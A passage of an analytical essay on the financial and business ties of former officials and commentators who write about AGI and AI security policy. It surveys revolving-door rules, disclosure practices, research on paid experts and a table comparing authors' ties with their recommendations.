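Michael also gained $24 million by selling his stake in Elon Musk's xAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. The stake had been worth about $1 million when he started the job. The Pentagon says he followed the rules. Selling shares ends a conflict of interest, but the official keeps any profit made before the sale. The public knows about both investments only because Michael had to report them.

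### From retirement to the boardroom

Before she leaves, the general must report that she has begun negotiating with the company within three business days of starting, under a rule reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. She must also file a notice of recusal if there is a conflict or the appearance of one.

After she retires, section 207 limits whom she can contact on the company's behalf. As GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out, the limits depend on her former duties:

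- She may never try to influence the government on a specific contract that she worked on personally and substantially.
- For two years, she may not do so on contracts that were pending under her responsibility during her last year.
- For one year, she may not ask the Army for any official action.

Breaking these rules is a crime. Section 1045 of the 2018 defense authorization act added a restriction that covers the whole Pentagon, not just an official's old service. According to the Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020), three- and four-star officers may not lobby the Pentagon's senior leaders for two years after leaving service, and one- and two-star officers must wait one year. Section 1045 has no penalty of its own. It also allows former officers to lobby Congress (Inside Political Law, 2018).

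A former official can also help the company internally. *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*, the section 207 regulation on CustomsMobile, gives the example of an official who joins a company whose contract she once managed. She may write a paper telling her new colleagues which officials to contact and what to tell them, as long as she doesn't contact the officials herself. Section 1045 restricts such help more when the company is lobbying the White House over a Pentagon contract, but not when it lobbies the Pentagon directly.

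The duties OpenAI announced for Dan Driscoll don't require him to contact the Army, so he could do plenty of work of this kind in his job. The public can't easily check what he does, because no rule makes him publish a list of his meetings.

### The magazine essay

The general's essay falls outside these restrictions. The section 207 regulation allows former officials to publish commentary in newspapers and magazines, even for an employer. In one of its examples, an economist who reviewed a merger at the Federal Trade Commission joins a trade association interested in that merger, and she may write an op-ed about it on the association's behalf. Section 1045 has a similar exception for articles and speeches that reach the public through the mass media.

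The general therefore can't phone a former colleague in the Army to recommend her company's software, but she can recommend it in an essay for a magazine he reads. The company may pay her to write the essay, and neither law requires her to mention her seat on its board. The Pentagon may need to review her draft, but such reviews are meant to protect classified information, not to inform readers about her finances.

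One good reason for the exception is that anyone can answer a published argument, whereas competitors may never hear about a private phone call. Another is that a law against former officials publishing their opinions would raise serious First Amendment problems. Both are much weaker reasons for letting an author omit a financial interest, since disclosing it would not stop anyone from publishing.

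Ties can stay hidden for months when disclosure is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months* reports that Miller, a former Trump administration official, criticized ChatGPT and other chatbots while holding up to $1 million of xAI stock. Her audience learned about the stock from a financial disclosure. She denied being paid for the posts and said they reflected her own views.

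### Commissions and consulting

When the general joins a federal commission, she becomes a government employee again, probably part-time. Part-time advisers usually file confidential financial reports. Ethics officials can read these reports and tell her to stay out of a discussion, but the public can't see them, as happened with Eric Schmidt's 38-page form. If she serves fewer than 60 days in her last year, the one-year ban on contacting the agency after she leaves also doesn't apply to her, according to a summary by the National Institutes of Health.

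Confidential filing makes it easier to recruit people who would not publish their finances for a few days of unpaid work a month. That concession is reasonable for a scientist who reviews grant applications, but harder to justify for the chairman of a commission that writes legislation and asks for $40 billion.

If the general works as a consultant instead, she normally has to disclose her clients only when she returns to government, and even then not necessarily all of them. Kim and Bruggeman (2021) explained in *Watchdogs concerned about some Biden appointees' opaque consulting work* that officials did not have to name clients who had paid them less than $5,000 or whose identities they had agreed to keep secret. Officials who had played only a general advisory role at the firm could also leave out clients.

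Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, disclosed more than the rules required. His consultancy, WestExec, had said it was bound by nondisclosure agreements, but he got permission from his major clients to name them, including Microsoft, Facebook and Boeing. Avril Haines, who became director of national intelligence, named Open Philanthropy as one of her clients at the same firm. Jake Sullivan had worked for another consultancy, Macro Advisory Partners, and a spokesperson said he would disclose his clients too. These lists came out when the consultants returned to office, so people who read their articles before then did not have this information.

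### Magazines, think tanks and universities

Publishers have handled similar ties differently. Foreign Affairs disclosed Schmidt's and Buchanan's ties beside the passages they affected, while The Atlantic did not disclose Schmidt's or Robert Work's.

Editors can disclose a writer's conflicts of interest only if they know about them. In January 2023 Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote a column for CNBC praising the choice of an oil executive to lead that year's UN climate talks. According to Responsible Statecraft's *DC think tank addresses undisclosed conflicts of interest*, the executive's company sponsored the council's energy forum. CNBC added a note complaining that no one had told it about this "obvious conflict of interest". The council said its donors were already listed on its website, and it added shorter notes to its own articles.

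A donor list was little help to readers of Kempe's column, who would have had to suspect a connection and then search for it. Some institutes don't even publish a list. The same article reported that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, where Matt Pottinger works, did not publicly disclose its donors. The Atlantic Council's list included several anonymous gifts, three of them worth at least $250,000 each. RAND does better by putting a funding note in the report itself.

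Harvard lists its professors' outside work but not their pay, as the dispute over Sullivan showed. The page is useful to a reporter investigating Sullivan, but a magazine reader is unlikely to find it. A note beside the article would reach far more readers than a university page or a donor list.

### Rishi Sunak and the British system

In October 2025 Britain published much more about a former prime minister's AI jobs than the United States requires a retired general to disclose. Rishi Sunak had become a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. Former ministers had to ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) for advice before taking such jobs. ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi* lists the letters about the Microsoft and Anthropic jobs, and others about Goldman Sachs and a speakers' agency.

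ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic notes that, as prime minister, Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded a government institute to study it. He had met Anthropic once, at a roundtable with other companies, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. ACOBA concluded that the job could not reasonably be seen as a reward, but worried that his contacts and knowledge could give Anthropic unfair access, particularly during a debate over how to regulate AI. *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns* (Hersey, 2025) reports similar concerns about Microsoft.

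ACOBA told Sunak not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, or advise the company on British government contracts, for two years after he left office. He had to limit his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing, and Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife founded. Readers of his writing about AI can look up both the job and the conditions on it.

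The conditions were weaker than they appear. The two-year limits ran from July 2024, when Sunak left office, so they expired only about nine months after his job at Anthropic was announced, though the ban on using privileged information had no end date. ACOBA could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and it did not require Sunak to mention Anthropic in his articles.

ACOBA closed on October 12, 2025, days after it published the advice on Sunak, as the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck* confirms. The government split ACOBA's work between that commission, which deals with civil servants, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards. It also said ministers who seriously broke the rules could lose their severance pay. Losing it would be a real penalty, but a small one compared with what a technology company can offer.

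### What reforms would cost

The easiest reform would be for magazines to ask contributors about investments, jobs and clients with a stake in the subject, and print the relevant ones in an author's note at the top of the article. This would take an editor a few minutes and deter few authors. Its value depends on how readers use the information, and experiments in other fields suggest that disclosure does not always help them.

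Public client lists would reveal more but could cost consultants business. Blinken's example shows that clients will sometimes agree to be named, but he could cite a cabinet post as the reason.

Recusal works well when an official has a few investments and many duties unrelated to them. It would have worked badly for Schmidt's commission, because a chairman with stakes in dozens of AI companies might have had to miss much of the discussion. A commission could choose a chairman with fewer investments, but that person would probably know the industry less well.

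Selling the investments solves that problem but is harder on the official. The federal rules in GovInfo's *Subchapter B—Government Ethics* (2021) provide for certificates of divestiture, which let officials who have to sell postpone tax on the gains. Shares in private startups can still be hard to sell, and a founder may refuse to give up a company for a temporary post. No agency can order an author who has already left government to sell investments.

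Longer cooling-off periods are the most disputed proposal. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and corruption, supported section 1045 in *Defense Lobbying Ban Might Drain the Pentagon Swamp* because it expected the law to slow the revolving door. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen the law. Responsible Statecraft reported that the proposal would apply the two-year ban only to the part of the Pentagon where an official had worked. A general who left the Army could then lobby the Navy immediately.

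The Pentagon, citing an independent report, argued that section 1045 hurts recruitment and retention and risks cutting the government off from former officials' expertise, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The concern is plausible, especially for AI engineers, who can earn far more outside government. But senior Pentagon officials would also benefit personally from looser rules when they left, so Congress should ask for figures on how many recruits the law has deterred.

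A longer ban would also not cover the general's essay. It could even make her writing more valuable to the company, because a magazine would be one of the few places where she could still legally make the company's case to the Army.

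## What studies of paid experts in other fields found

Disclosure rules and lobbying bans assume that money can change an expert's judgment. Medical researchers have tested that assumption for decades. There is less evidence on closer parallels to essays on AGI, such as think tank reports on nuclear weapons and television commentary by retired generals. Psychologists have also studied what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest.

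### Drug and device trials

Most reports of clinical trials name who paid for them, so researchers can sort trials by funder and compare the results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that had done this for drugs and medical devices. The papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

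Studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies reached a favorable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.34 figure is 1.19 to 1.51, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality and the evidence on whether products worked as only moderate.

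These figures don't prove that company researchers are dishonest. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did no worse at assigning patients to treatments, keeping track of them or choosing which outcomes to report, and did better at blinding, which means hiding from people in a trial who is getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues still concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks of study quality miss.

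A company can create such a bias without falsifying anything, for example by testing its drug against a weak competing drug. It may also mainly fund trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work. That selection alone would give sponsored trials better results.

The conclusions of sponsored studies were 0.83 times as likely as those of other studies to agree with the studies' own results. This difference is harder to explain by the choice of drugs, and it suggests that some authors described their findings more favorably than the data justified. The estimate is based on six papers, and its confidence interval reaches 0.98, so the difference could be very small.

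More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 percent of 303 trials funded entirely by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of 106 trials with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are an unusual sample, because doctors have more reason to cite a trial of a drug that works. The comparison also excludes trials without industry funding.

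An essay on AGI has fewer safeguards than a drug trial. Its author doesn't have to publish a plan in advance, use a control group or report results that weaken the argument. A financial interest can therefore affect an essay more easily, but we can't use the medical studies to estimate how much.

### Think tanks and nuclear weapons

Experts on nuclear weapons, like experts on AGI, give advice about a kind of war that nobody has fought. Egeland and Pelopidas summarized their 2022 study of who pays for advice on nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*. They looked at the funding of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and national security, and interviewed think tank analysts and managers who give them grants.

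All 45 institutions acknowledged receiving money from companies that help make nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. This category is broad and would include a small grant from the foreign ministry of an American ally. Most of the think tanks did not publish the exact amounts they received, so it is hard to test whether those with more of this money write differently.

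The interviews are more informative. Most of the analysts admitted censoring themselves, and all considered self-censorship a serious problem in their field. Some changed their arguments to avoid offending a current or future funder, and some avoided certain topics altogether. Several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare funders away.

Outright censorship was rare, though one analyst described how a whole project ended after a major funder intervened. The summary at the top of Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) emphasized the industry's efforts to censor critics, but Egeland and Pelopidas were more worried about how funders choose whom to support, a choice that determines which institutes can afford to write reports even when the funder never interferes with them.

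A grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems acknowledged having little interest in the research itself and said they "would go elsewhere" for solid analysis. The manager said the company gave money to improve its brand, and in the hope that the recipients would think twice before saying anything that might harm it.

Analysts have little reason to invent stories about their own timidity, so their admissions are good evidence that donors sometimes influence them. But interviews can't establish how often this happens or how much it changes what think tanks publish. The people who agreed to talk about donors may also have been unusually troubled by them. Egeland and Pelopidas say they value the work of many of the think tanks they studied and are mainly concerned about the money's effect on the field as a whole.

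*Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023) found that when news articles about American arms and the war in Ukraine mentioned a think tank, it was usually one whose funders profit from military spending. Freeman did not try to show that the funding had caused the think tanks' opinions. He wrote the brief for the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a more restrained foreign policy and wants reporters to quote other experts.

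Self-censorship of this kind is most plausible at AI policy institutes that depend on one or two donors, such as the Special Competitive Studies Project, which relied on Schmidt's charity. An analyst there might hesitate to publish a paper arguing that military drones are a poor investment. Self-censorship is much less plausible for Schmidt, who provides the money.

Funding for AI policy research is also less one-sided. Egeland and Pelopidas found that money from supporters of nuclear abolition was minuscule compared with money from the other side. In AI, a chipmaker that wants to sell to China, a developer that wants to stop those sales and a philanthropist who fears superintelligence may all pay for research. An analyst who offends one of them has some chance of finding work with another.

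### Retired officers on television

Retired officers who explained the Iraq war on television are the best-documented precedent for former officials who comment on policies in which they have a stake. In April 2008 the New York Times published an investigation of them, using 8,000 pages of emails, transcripts and other records that it had sued the Pentagon to obtain. Barstow (2008) showed that since 2002 the Pentagon had recruited more than 75 retired officers, most of them television or radio analysts, to generate favorable coverage. The Pentagon gave them private briefings, talking points and trips to Iraq, and called them "message force multipliers" in internal documents.

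Several dozen of these analysts represented more than 150 military contractors between them, as lobbyists, executives, directors or consultants. Viewers rarely heard about this work, and sometimes the networks did not know about it.

A few analysts told Barstow they had held back criticism for business reasons. Timur Eads, a Fox analyst and an executive at a contractor, sometimes kept quiet because he feared that a general might call and say, "Kill that contract." He did not say on television that he thought the Pentagon was misleading the analysts about the progress of Iraq's security forces. Robert Bevelacqua, whose new company hoped for military contracts, left a briefing in early 2003 alarmed that officials had no hard evidence of Iraqi weapons stockpiles, but he did not tell his viewers.

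Analysts with no contractor ties also hesitated to criticize military leaders, many of whom were their friends. William Nash, a retired general who worked for ABC, said of the Army, "It is my life." The Pentagon could also stop inviting critics to its briefings, which would have made them less useful to their networks. The documents showed no explicit exchange of commentary for contracts, and many analysts strongly denied that their business interests had affected what they said.

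In a second article that November, Barstow examined Barry McCaffrey, a retired general who worked for NBC. In June 2007 McCaffrey became a consultant for Defense Solutions, a small company that wanted to supply Iraq with 5,000 armored vehicles from Eastern Europe. Four days after the contract began, he recommended the company's offer to David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, without mentioning that the company was paying him. The following month he told Congress that Iraq should get 5,000 armored vehicles, and he criticized a plan to send several hundred made by a competitor.

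McCaffrey had argued for equipping the Iraqis before Defense Solutions hired him, so the company did not give him the idea. But after it hired him, he asked for the number of vehicles it wanted to sell and attacked its competitor's plan. The company seems to have chosen him for his existing view and then influenced the details of what he recommended. A reader who knew only that his general position had not changed would miss that influence.

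McCaffrey's opinion of Iraq's security forces did change. He had described them as "badly equipped, badly trained, politically unreliable" before he joined the board of DynCorp, a contractor that was helping to train Iraqi police. In 2005, as a DynCorp director, he returned from a trip to Iraq and reported that the training was succeeding. Only months earlier, another retired general had told President Bush that it was going poorly. But the military had planned McCaffrey's trip to show him progress, so DynCorp may not be the reason he changed his mind.

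McCaffrey replied that he had been an early and serious critic of Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, and his lawyer said the criticism had cost him business with contractors. NBC's president called him an independent voice. McCaffrey's main complaint was that Rumsfeld was fighting the war too cheaply. Barstow noted that this complaint fit both McCaffrey's long-held views and the interests of companies that sold military equipment.

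Disclosure forms can fail, as CNN's did. The network required its analysts to list their outside income, and James Marks reported that McNeil Technologies paid him. He did not have to describe his work there on the form, and CNN did not follow up. His job was to win government contracts, and in 2006 he was bidding for one worth $4.6 billion while discussing Iraq on the air. CNN ended its relationship with Marks after it learned the details in 2007.

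### What the official inquiries concluded

The April article led members of Congress to ask for several investigations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had to decide whether the Pentagon had broken a ban on spending public money on propaganda. GAO's lawyers concluded in *Department of Defense-Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts* (2009) that it had not, although they had "no doubt" that the Pentagon was trying to influence public opinion. They did not examine the analysts' business ties, as Inside Defense pointed out.

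The Pentagon's inspector general cleared the program in a January 2009 report, then withdrew the report as flawed and removed it from the internet, according to Free Government Information. The inspector general's second report, *Review of Matters Related to the Office of the Assistant Secretary*, followed in November 2011 and found that the program had complied with Pentagon policy. It identified 43 analysts with ties to contractors but found no evidence that any of them had used those ties to profit from information they received.

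The investigators relied heavily on what the analysts told them. They asked 35 of the 43 whether they had benefited; 34 said no and one gave an ambiguous answer. They did not interview government contracting officials, or any contractors except those an analyst owned. They reported that only two of 40 current and former Pentagon employees had known about any analyst's contractor ties. But a former Pentagon aide who had helped run the program had told Barstow that officials knew some analysts saw their access as a business advantage.

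The Washington Times (2011) described the result as the fourth time a federal agency had found no improper conduct. It said the inspector general had cleared the program twice, but he had withdrawn one of the two reports. The Federal Communications Commission was still investigating whether the analysts should have told viewers more.

These findings are a fair response to the claim that the Pentagon rewarded praise with contracts. But the inquiries into propaganda and profit did not examine whether contractor ties changed what analysts said. Eads might have gained nothing from a briefing and still have kept quiet to protect a contract his company already had.

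Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon could influence the former officials who work for them in the same way, because these officials are also discussing their employer's customer. However, Barstow had better evidence than anyone has about most AGI authors, because he could compare what the analysts said on television with emails, transcripts and their later confessions. Readers can't tell from a published essay alone what doubts its author left out.

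### Advisers, estimators and jars of coins

An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that telling the audience about the ties, the remedy Barstow's articles suggest, can make things worse.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each an estimator or an adviser. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

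An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they had good reason to be honest. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, from $1 up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. If a jar held $20, a perfect guess would earn the estimator $5 and an adviser with a conflict of interest nothing, while a guess of $23 would earn the estimator $2.50 and that adviser $4.

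Half of the estimators whose advisers had a conflict saw a warning, in large bold type directly under the advice, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed. The other half saw no warning. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
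| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict. Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators trusted the advice somewhat less, but the gap between the suggestions and their guesses grew by only about $2.50. Their guesses became less accurate, and they tended to earn less and their advisers more. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the changes in earnings were just short of significance.

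Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it, which they called strategic exaggeration. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect they called moral licensing.

One flaw in the experiment was that even advisers with no conflict underestimated what the jars held, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. With disclosure, the estimators' average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied widely. When the researchers recalculated earnings using the estimates of advisers with no conflict in place of the true values, disclosure still lowered the estimators' earnings.

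### Later evidence on disclosure

Cain's dissertation reports a second experiment that avoided this problem. 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, each keeping the same adviser throughout. The houses sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly after a disclosure, which tended to make them more accurate. They had photographs, maps and details of each house, so a warning seems more useful to people who can check the advice themselves.

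In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested their two explanations further and described how each could lead advisers to give more biased advice. Other researchers have had more encouraging results. Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed this disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They acknowledged that feedback, penalties and professional norms might reduce the harm, but argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear the adviser is lying. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the distinction between lying and sincere bias matters here because most former officials who write about AGI probably believe what they write.

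Vague warnings may do very little. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read only that the person "may have been trying" to push them one way or the other. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. A magazine's note that an author has "invested in technology companies" is closer to the vague warning, because readers can't learn from it which way to adjust.

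Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarizes studies of laws that require drug companies to reveal their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of branded and generic drugs. A federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies began paying more money to fewer doctors.

Disclosure can also change who is willing to advise. When Defense Secretary Robert Gates required retired officers who worked as Pentagon "senior mentors" to file public financial disclosures, nearly all of those in the inspector general's count left. The count, reported in POGO's *98 Percent of Former Military Officers Drop Out of Pentagon Program*, covers the Navy, the Marines and three special combatant commands. The Pentagon lost their experience, whether they had conflicts to hide or simply wanted to keep their finances private.

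Magazine readers have some advantages over the students who estimated the coins in a jar. They can read other authors, and they have no personal relationship with the writer that might make it awkward to ignore the advice. But the students who were told of their adviser's conflict knew that the adviser wanted a high estimate, while a reader who learns that Jake Sullivan advises D.E. Shaw doesn't know which chip policy the fund would prefer, if it has a preference.

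### Forecasts that take years to check

Lundh and colleagues could count how often studies found that a drug worked, and Cain and colleagues knew how much money was in each jar. No one can yet check an essay about AGI in 2030 against the correct answer. Even in 2030, the author and critics may disagree about whether AGI has arrived because they define it differently.

Some of the television analysts' claims were easier to check than forecasts about AGI. McCaffrey predicted before the invasion that Iraq's forces would collapse within 21 days, and Baghdad fell about three weeks after the war began. He also told viewers that the occupation would be benign, which took months of insurgency to disprove. Forecasts about AGI can take much longer to test, and an author's shares may rise in the meantime because investors believe the forecast.

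Policy recommendations are even harder to test, because there is no equivalent of a placebo group to show what would have happened under a different policy. If the United States races to build AGI and avoids a war with China, supporters will say that racing deterred China, and critics will say that China was never going to attack.

Researchers could still learn something by asking authors with and without company ties to forecast the same events, using the same definitions and dates. If authors with ties gave earlier dates for AGI, the reason could be that people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to form such ties. Their forecasts might also turn out to be right.

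## Whether the ties explain what the authors say

Published work already allows a rough comparison between former officials with company ties and people without them. Ideally, the second group would know the same field, write for the same officials and have no stake in the conclusions. Few such people exist, because nearly everyone who writes seriously about AI and security has an employer, donors or investments with an interest in the subject. The best available substitute is a group whose interests differ from those of the former officials with company ties.

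### A comparison group

Richard Danzig, who was Bill Clinton's secretary of the Navy, has a career much like theirs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025), he warned that officials urgently needed to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity. He explained why in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. The first country to get a powerful new model can use it to repair its own software before anyone attacks, or to plant hidden weaknesses in an opponent's systems. This advantage is large but disappears once others have similar models.

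Danzig doubts that AGI is a useful concept. He expects AI to improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and he complains that officials use the prospect of AGI as an excuse to put off changes they could make now. But he wants the government to invest more in AI companies and exchange staff with them. He thinks the government must have some control over a superintelligence if anyone builds one.

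According to MIT's *Richard Danzig Session Overview*, Danzig has consulted for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies and has been a fellow at a Johns Hopkins laboratory, a trustee of RAND and a director of Saffron Hill Ventures, a European investment firm. It is unclear whether the firm would gain anything from his advice. RAND, which published his paper, depends on research clients and donors.

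Matan Chorev and Joel Predd, also of RAND, do not forecast when AGI will arrive. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), they recall that the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine wrecked the plans of presidents whose advisers had seen many of the underlying trends. They want Washington to plan for an AI crisis that could come this decade, by reducing the risks and making the country more competitive. RAND's web page for the essay names no funder. Predd and his RAND colleague Jim Mitre also co-edited the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

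Mark Beall is far more alarmed. He was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) said AGI might be only three years away and mattered more than competition with China. He asked for tighter export controls, faster military adoption of AI and many more power plants. But he said the race to AGI could only be "survived", called for a treaty with China, and wanted the government to prepare plans for nationalizing AI development in an emergency.

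Beall has professional reasons to warn about AI risks. He co-founded Gladstone AI, a consultancy that wrote a report on those risks for the State Department, according to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*. He now runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, which Legis1 describes as lobbying Congress for federal testing and safeguards. The network's donors are unknown here and could have interests of their own, though no AI company would hire a lobbyist to suggest nationalizing it.

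Alvin Wang Graylin comes from industry and rejects the idea of an AI race. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he described as "complete BS" the belief that America can't slow down because China won't. He said that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States and mainly wants good AI in its factories, hospitals and schools. He pointed out that China had turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chipmakers, which would be a strange choice for a country trying to reach AGI first. He proposed hotlines, shared warnings about security flaws and a joint international laboratory to build models.

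Graylin also has business ties. Metaverse Safety Week's *Alvin Wang Graylin* says he was president of the electronics company HTC in China from 2016 to 2023 and then became one of its global vice presidents. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Alvin W. Graylin* adds that he has invested in more than 100 startups and advises leaders of Fortune 100 companies. Someone with this background could easily profit from better relations with China. But Graylin also warned of an AI investment bubble, and that warning could hurt anyone who owns shares in technology startups.

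These writers show which opinions people without a particular tie hold, but not how common those opinions are. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea. It reports a survey of 111 people who work on national security, 87 percent of them current or former US government staff. The respondents' median forecast for AGI was 2032, and 54 percent thought AI would make a dangerous escalation between the United States and China more likely.

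The survey is also an imperfect comparison. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, recruited participants through professional networks, which probably attracted those who already took AI seriously. Some participants came from the private sector, and the results don't separate people with company ties from everyone else. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also backs a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe.

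The people in both groups also know one another. Matheny told the Senate in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he had served on the commission Schmidt chaired. Matheny runs RAND, where Mitre and Predd work and Danzig is a trustee. Tantum Collins, who wrote with Ben Buchanan and once worked at Google DeepMind, co-hosted the interview with Danzig. When they agree, they may have reached the same conclusion separately or learned it from each other.

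### Four tests of each tie

The table applies four tests to the main cases. "Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Author and tie | What the company or fund would gain from | What the author recommended | Did the author say it before the tie? | Do people without the tie say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, owner of drone companies and AI investor | Orders for drones and military AI | Buying cheap drones from startups, more public spending on AI | Drones in general, yes; changes to procurement, partly; AI spending, unknown | Partly: many survey respondents also blame slow procurement |
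| Robert Work, chairman of a military AI company | Military purchases of AI | Rapid deployment of military AI | Yes, by his and Schmidt's account | Yes, Beall |
| Matt Pottinger, co-author with Anthropic's chief executive | Weaker Chinese competitors | Tighter chip controls | Toughness on China, yes; very powerful AI by 2027, unknown | Yes, Jake Sullivan and Beall |
| Paul Nakasone, OpenAI director | Government business and trust | Partnership between government and AI companies | Yes | Yes, Danzig |
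| Jake Sullivan, consultant to D.E. Shaw | Unknown | Strict chip controls | Yes | Yes, Beall |
| Robert O'Brien, chairman of a consultancy | Unknown, because its clients are secret | Fewer chip controls | Unknown | Yes, Graylin |
| Ben Buchanan, adviser to Anthropic | Chip controls, electricity and government business | All three | Chip controls, yes; the rest, unknown | Yes, Sullivan on chips and Danzig on partnership |
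| Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic employee | Chip controls and military sales | Both | Chip controls, yes; military AI, unknown | Yes, Beall |

In six of the eight cases, the company would gain from at least part of what the author recommended. This is weak evidence that the ties explain the recommendations, because AI companies have an interest in so many policies that almost any long essay on AI strategy would contain something that benefits them.

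Seven of the eight had taken at least part of their position before the tie began. This is good evidence that companies usually chose people who already agreed with them, or that these people chose the companies. It is weaker evidence that the ties did not change specific recommendations, since an author can keep the same general opinion for 20 years and still change which product, deadline or exception to recommend.

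The last test rules out very little. Danzig's support for partnership shows that a former official can favor it without joining OpenAI's board, but Nakasone might still have become more enthusiastic after he joined. It would help to know how common each opinion is among experts without such ties. If nine in ten former officials without such ties wanted tighter chip controls, Chhabra's tie to Anthropic would not be needed to explain why he wants them too.

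### Whether AGI is near

Ties explain little about who says AGI is near, because most of these authors don't say it. Nakasone has given no date for AGI. Sullivan and Feldman planned for futures with and without superintelligence. Buchanan defended chip controls without assuming that AGI was coming. According to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Schmidt and Selina Xu argued in a New York Times op-ed that people should stop obsessing over AGI. Schmidt had, however, already co-written a strategy for superintelligence.

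Schmidt's op-ed doesn't fit the simplest theory about hype, that financial ties lead people to play up AGI. Developers raising money to build AGI have that incentive, but a defense investor may have a financial reason to play it down. Schmidt's drone companies make money if the Pentagon buys weapons now, and officials who expect AGI to change everything soon may prefer to wait. Danzig complained about this kind of delay.

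Pottinger is the main exception, because he and Dario Amodei wrote in an op-ed that they expected very powerful AI by 2027, five years before the survey's median date for AGI. The date probably came from Amodei, but Beall, who worked for an advocacy group, gave one almost as early. The survey also used a broader definition, human-level ability in all domains, while Amodei and Pottinger wrote about most fields of science and engineering.

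Other security writers ask Washington to prepare for AGI without claiming to know when it will arrive. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that nobody knows whether AGI is possible but that officials should take precautions anyway. It appeared on the website of the Center for a New American Security, whose head sits on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, so it is not fully independent of the industry either. But it suggests that an AGI might escape human control entirely, a warning the industry has no reason to welcome.

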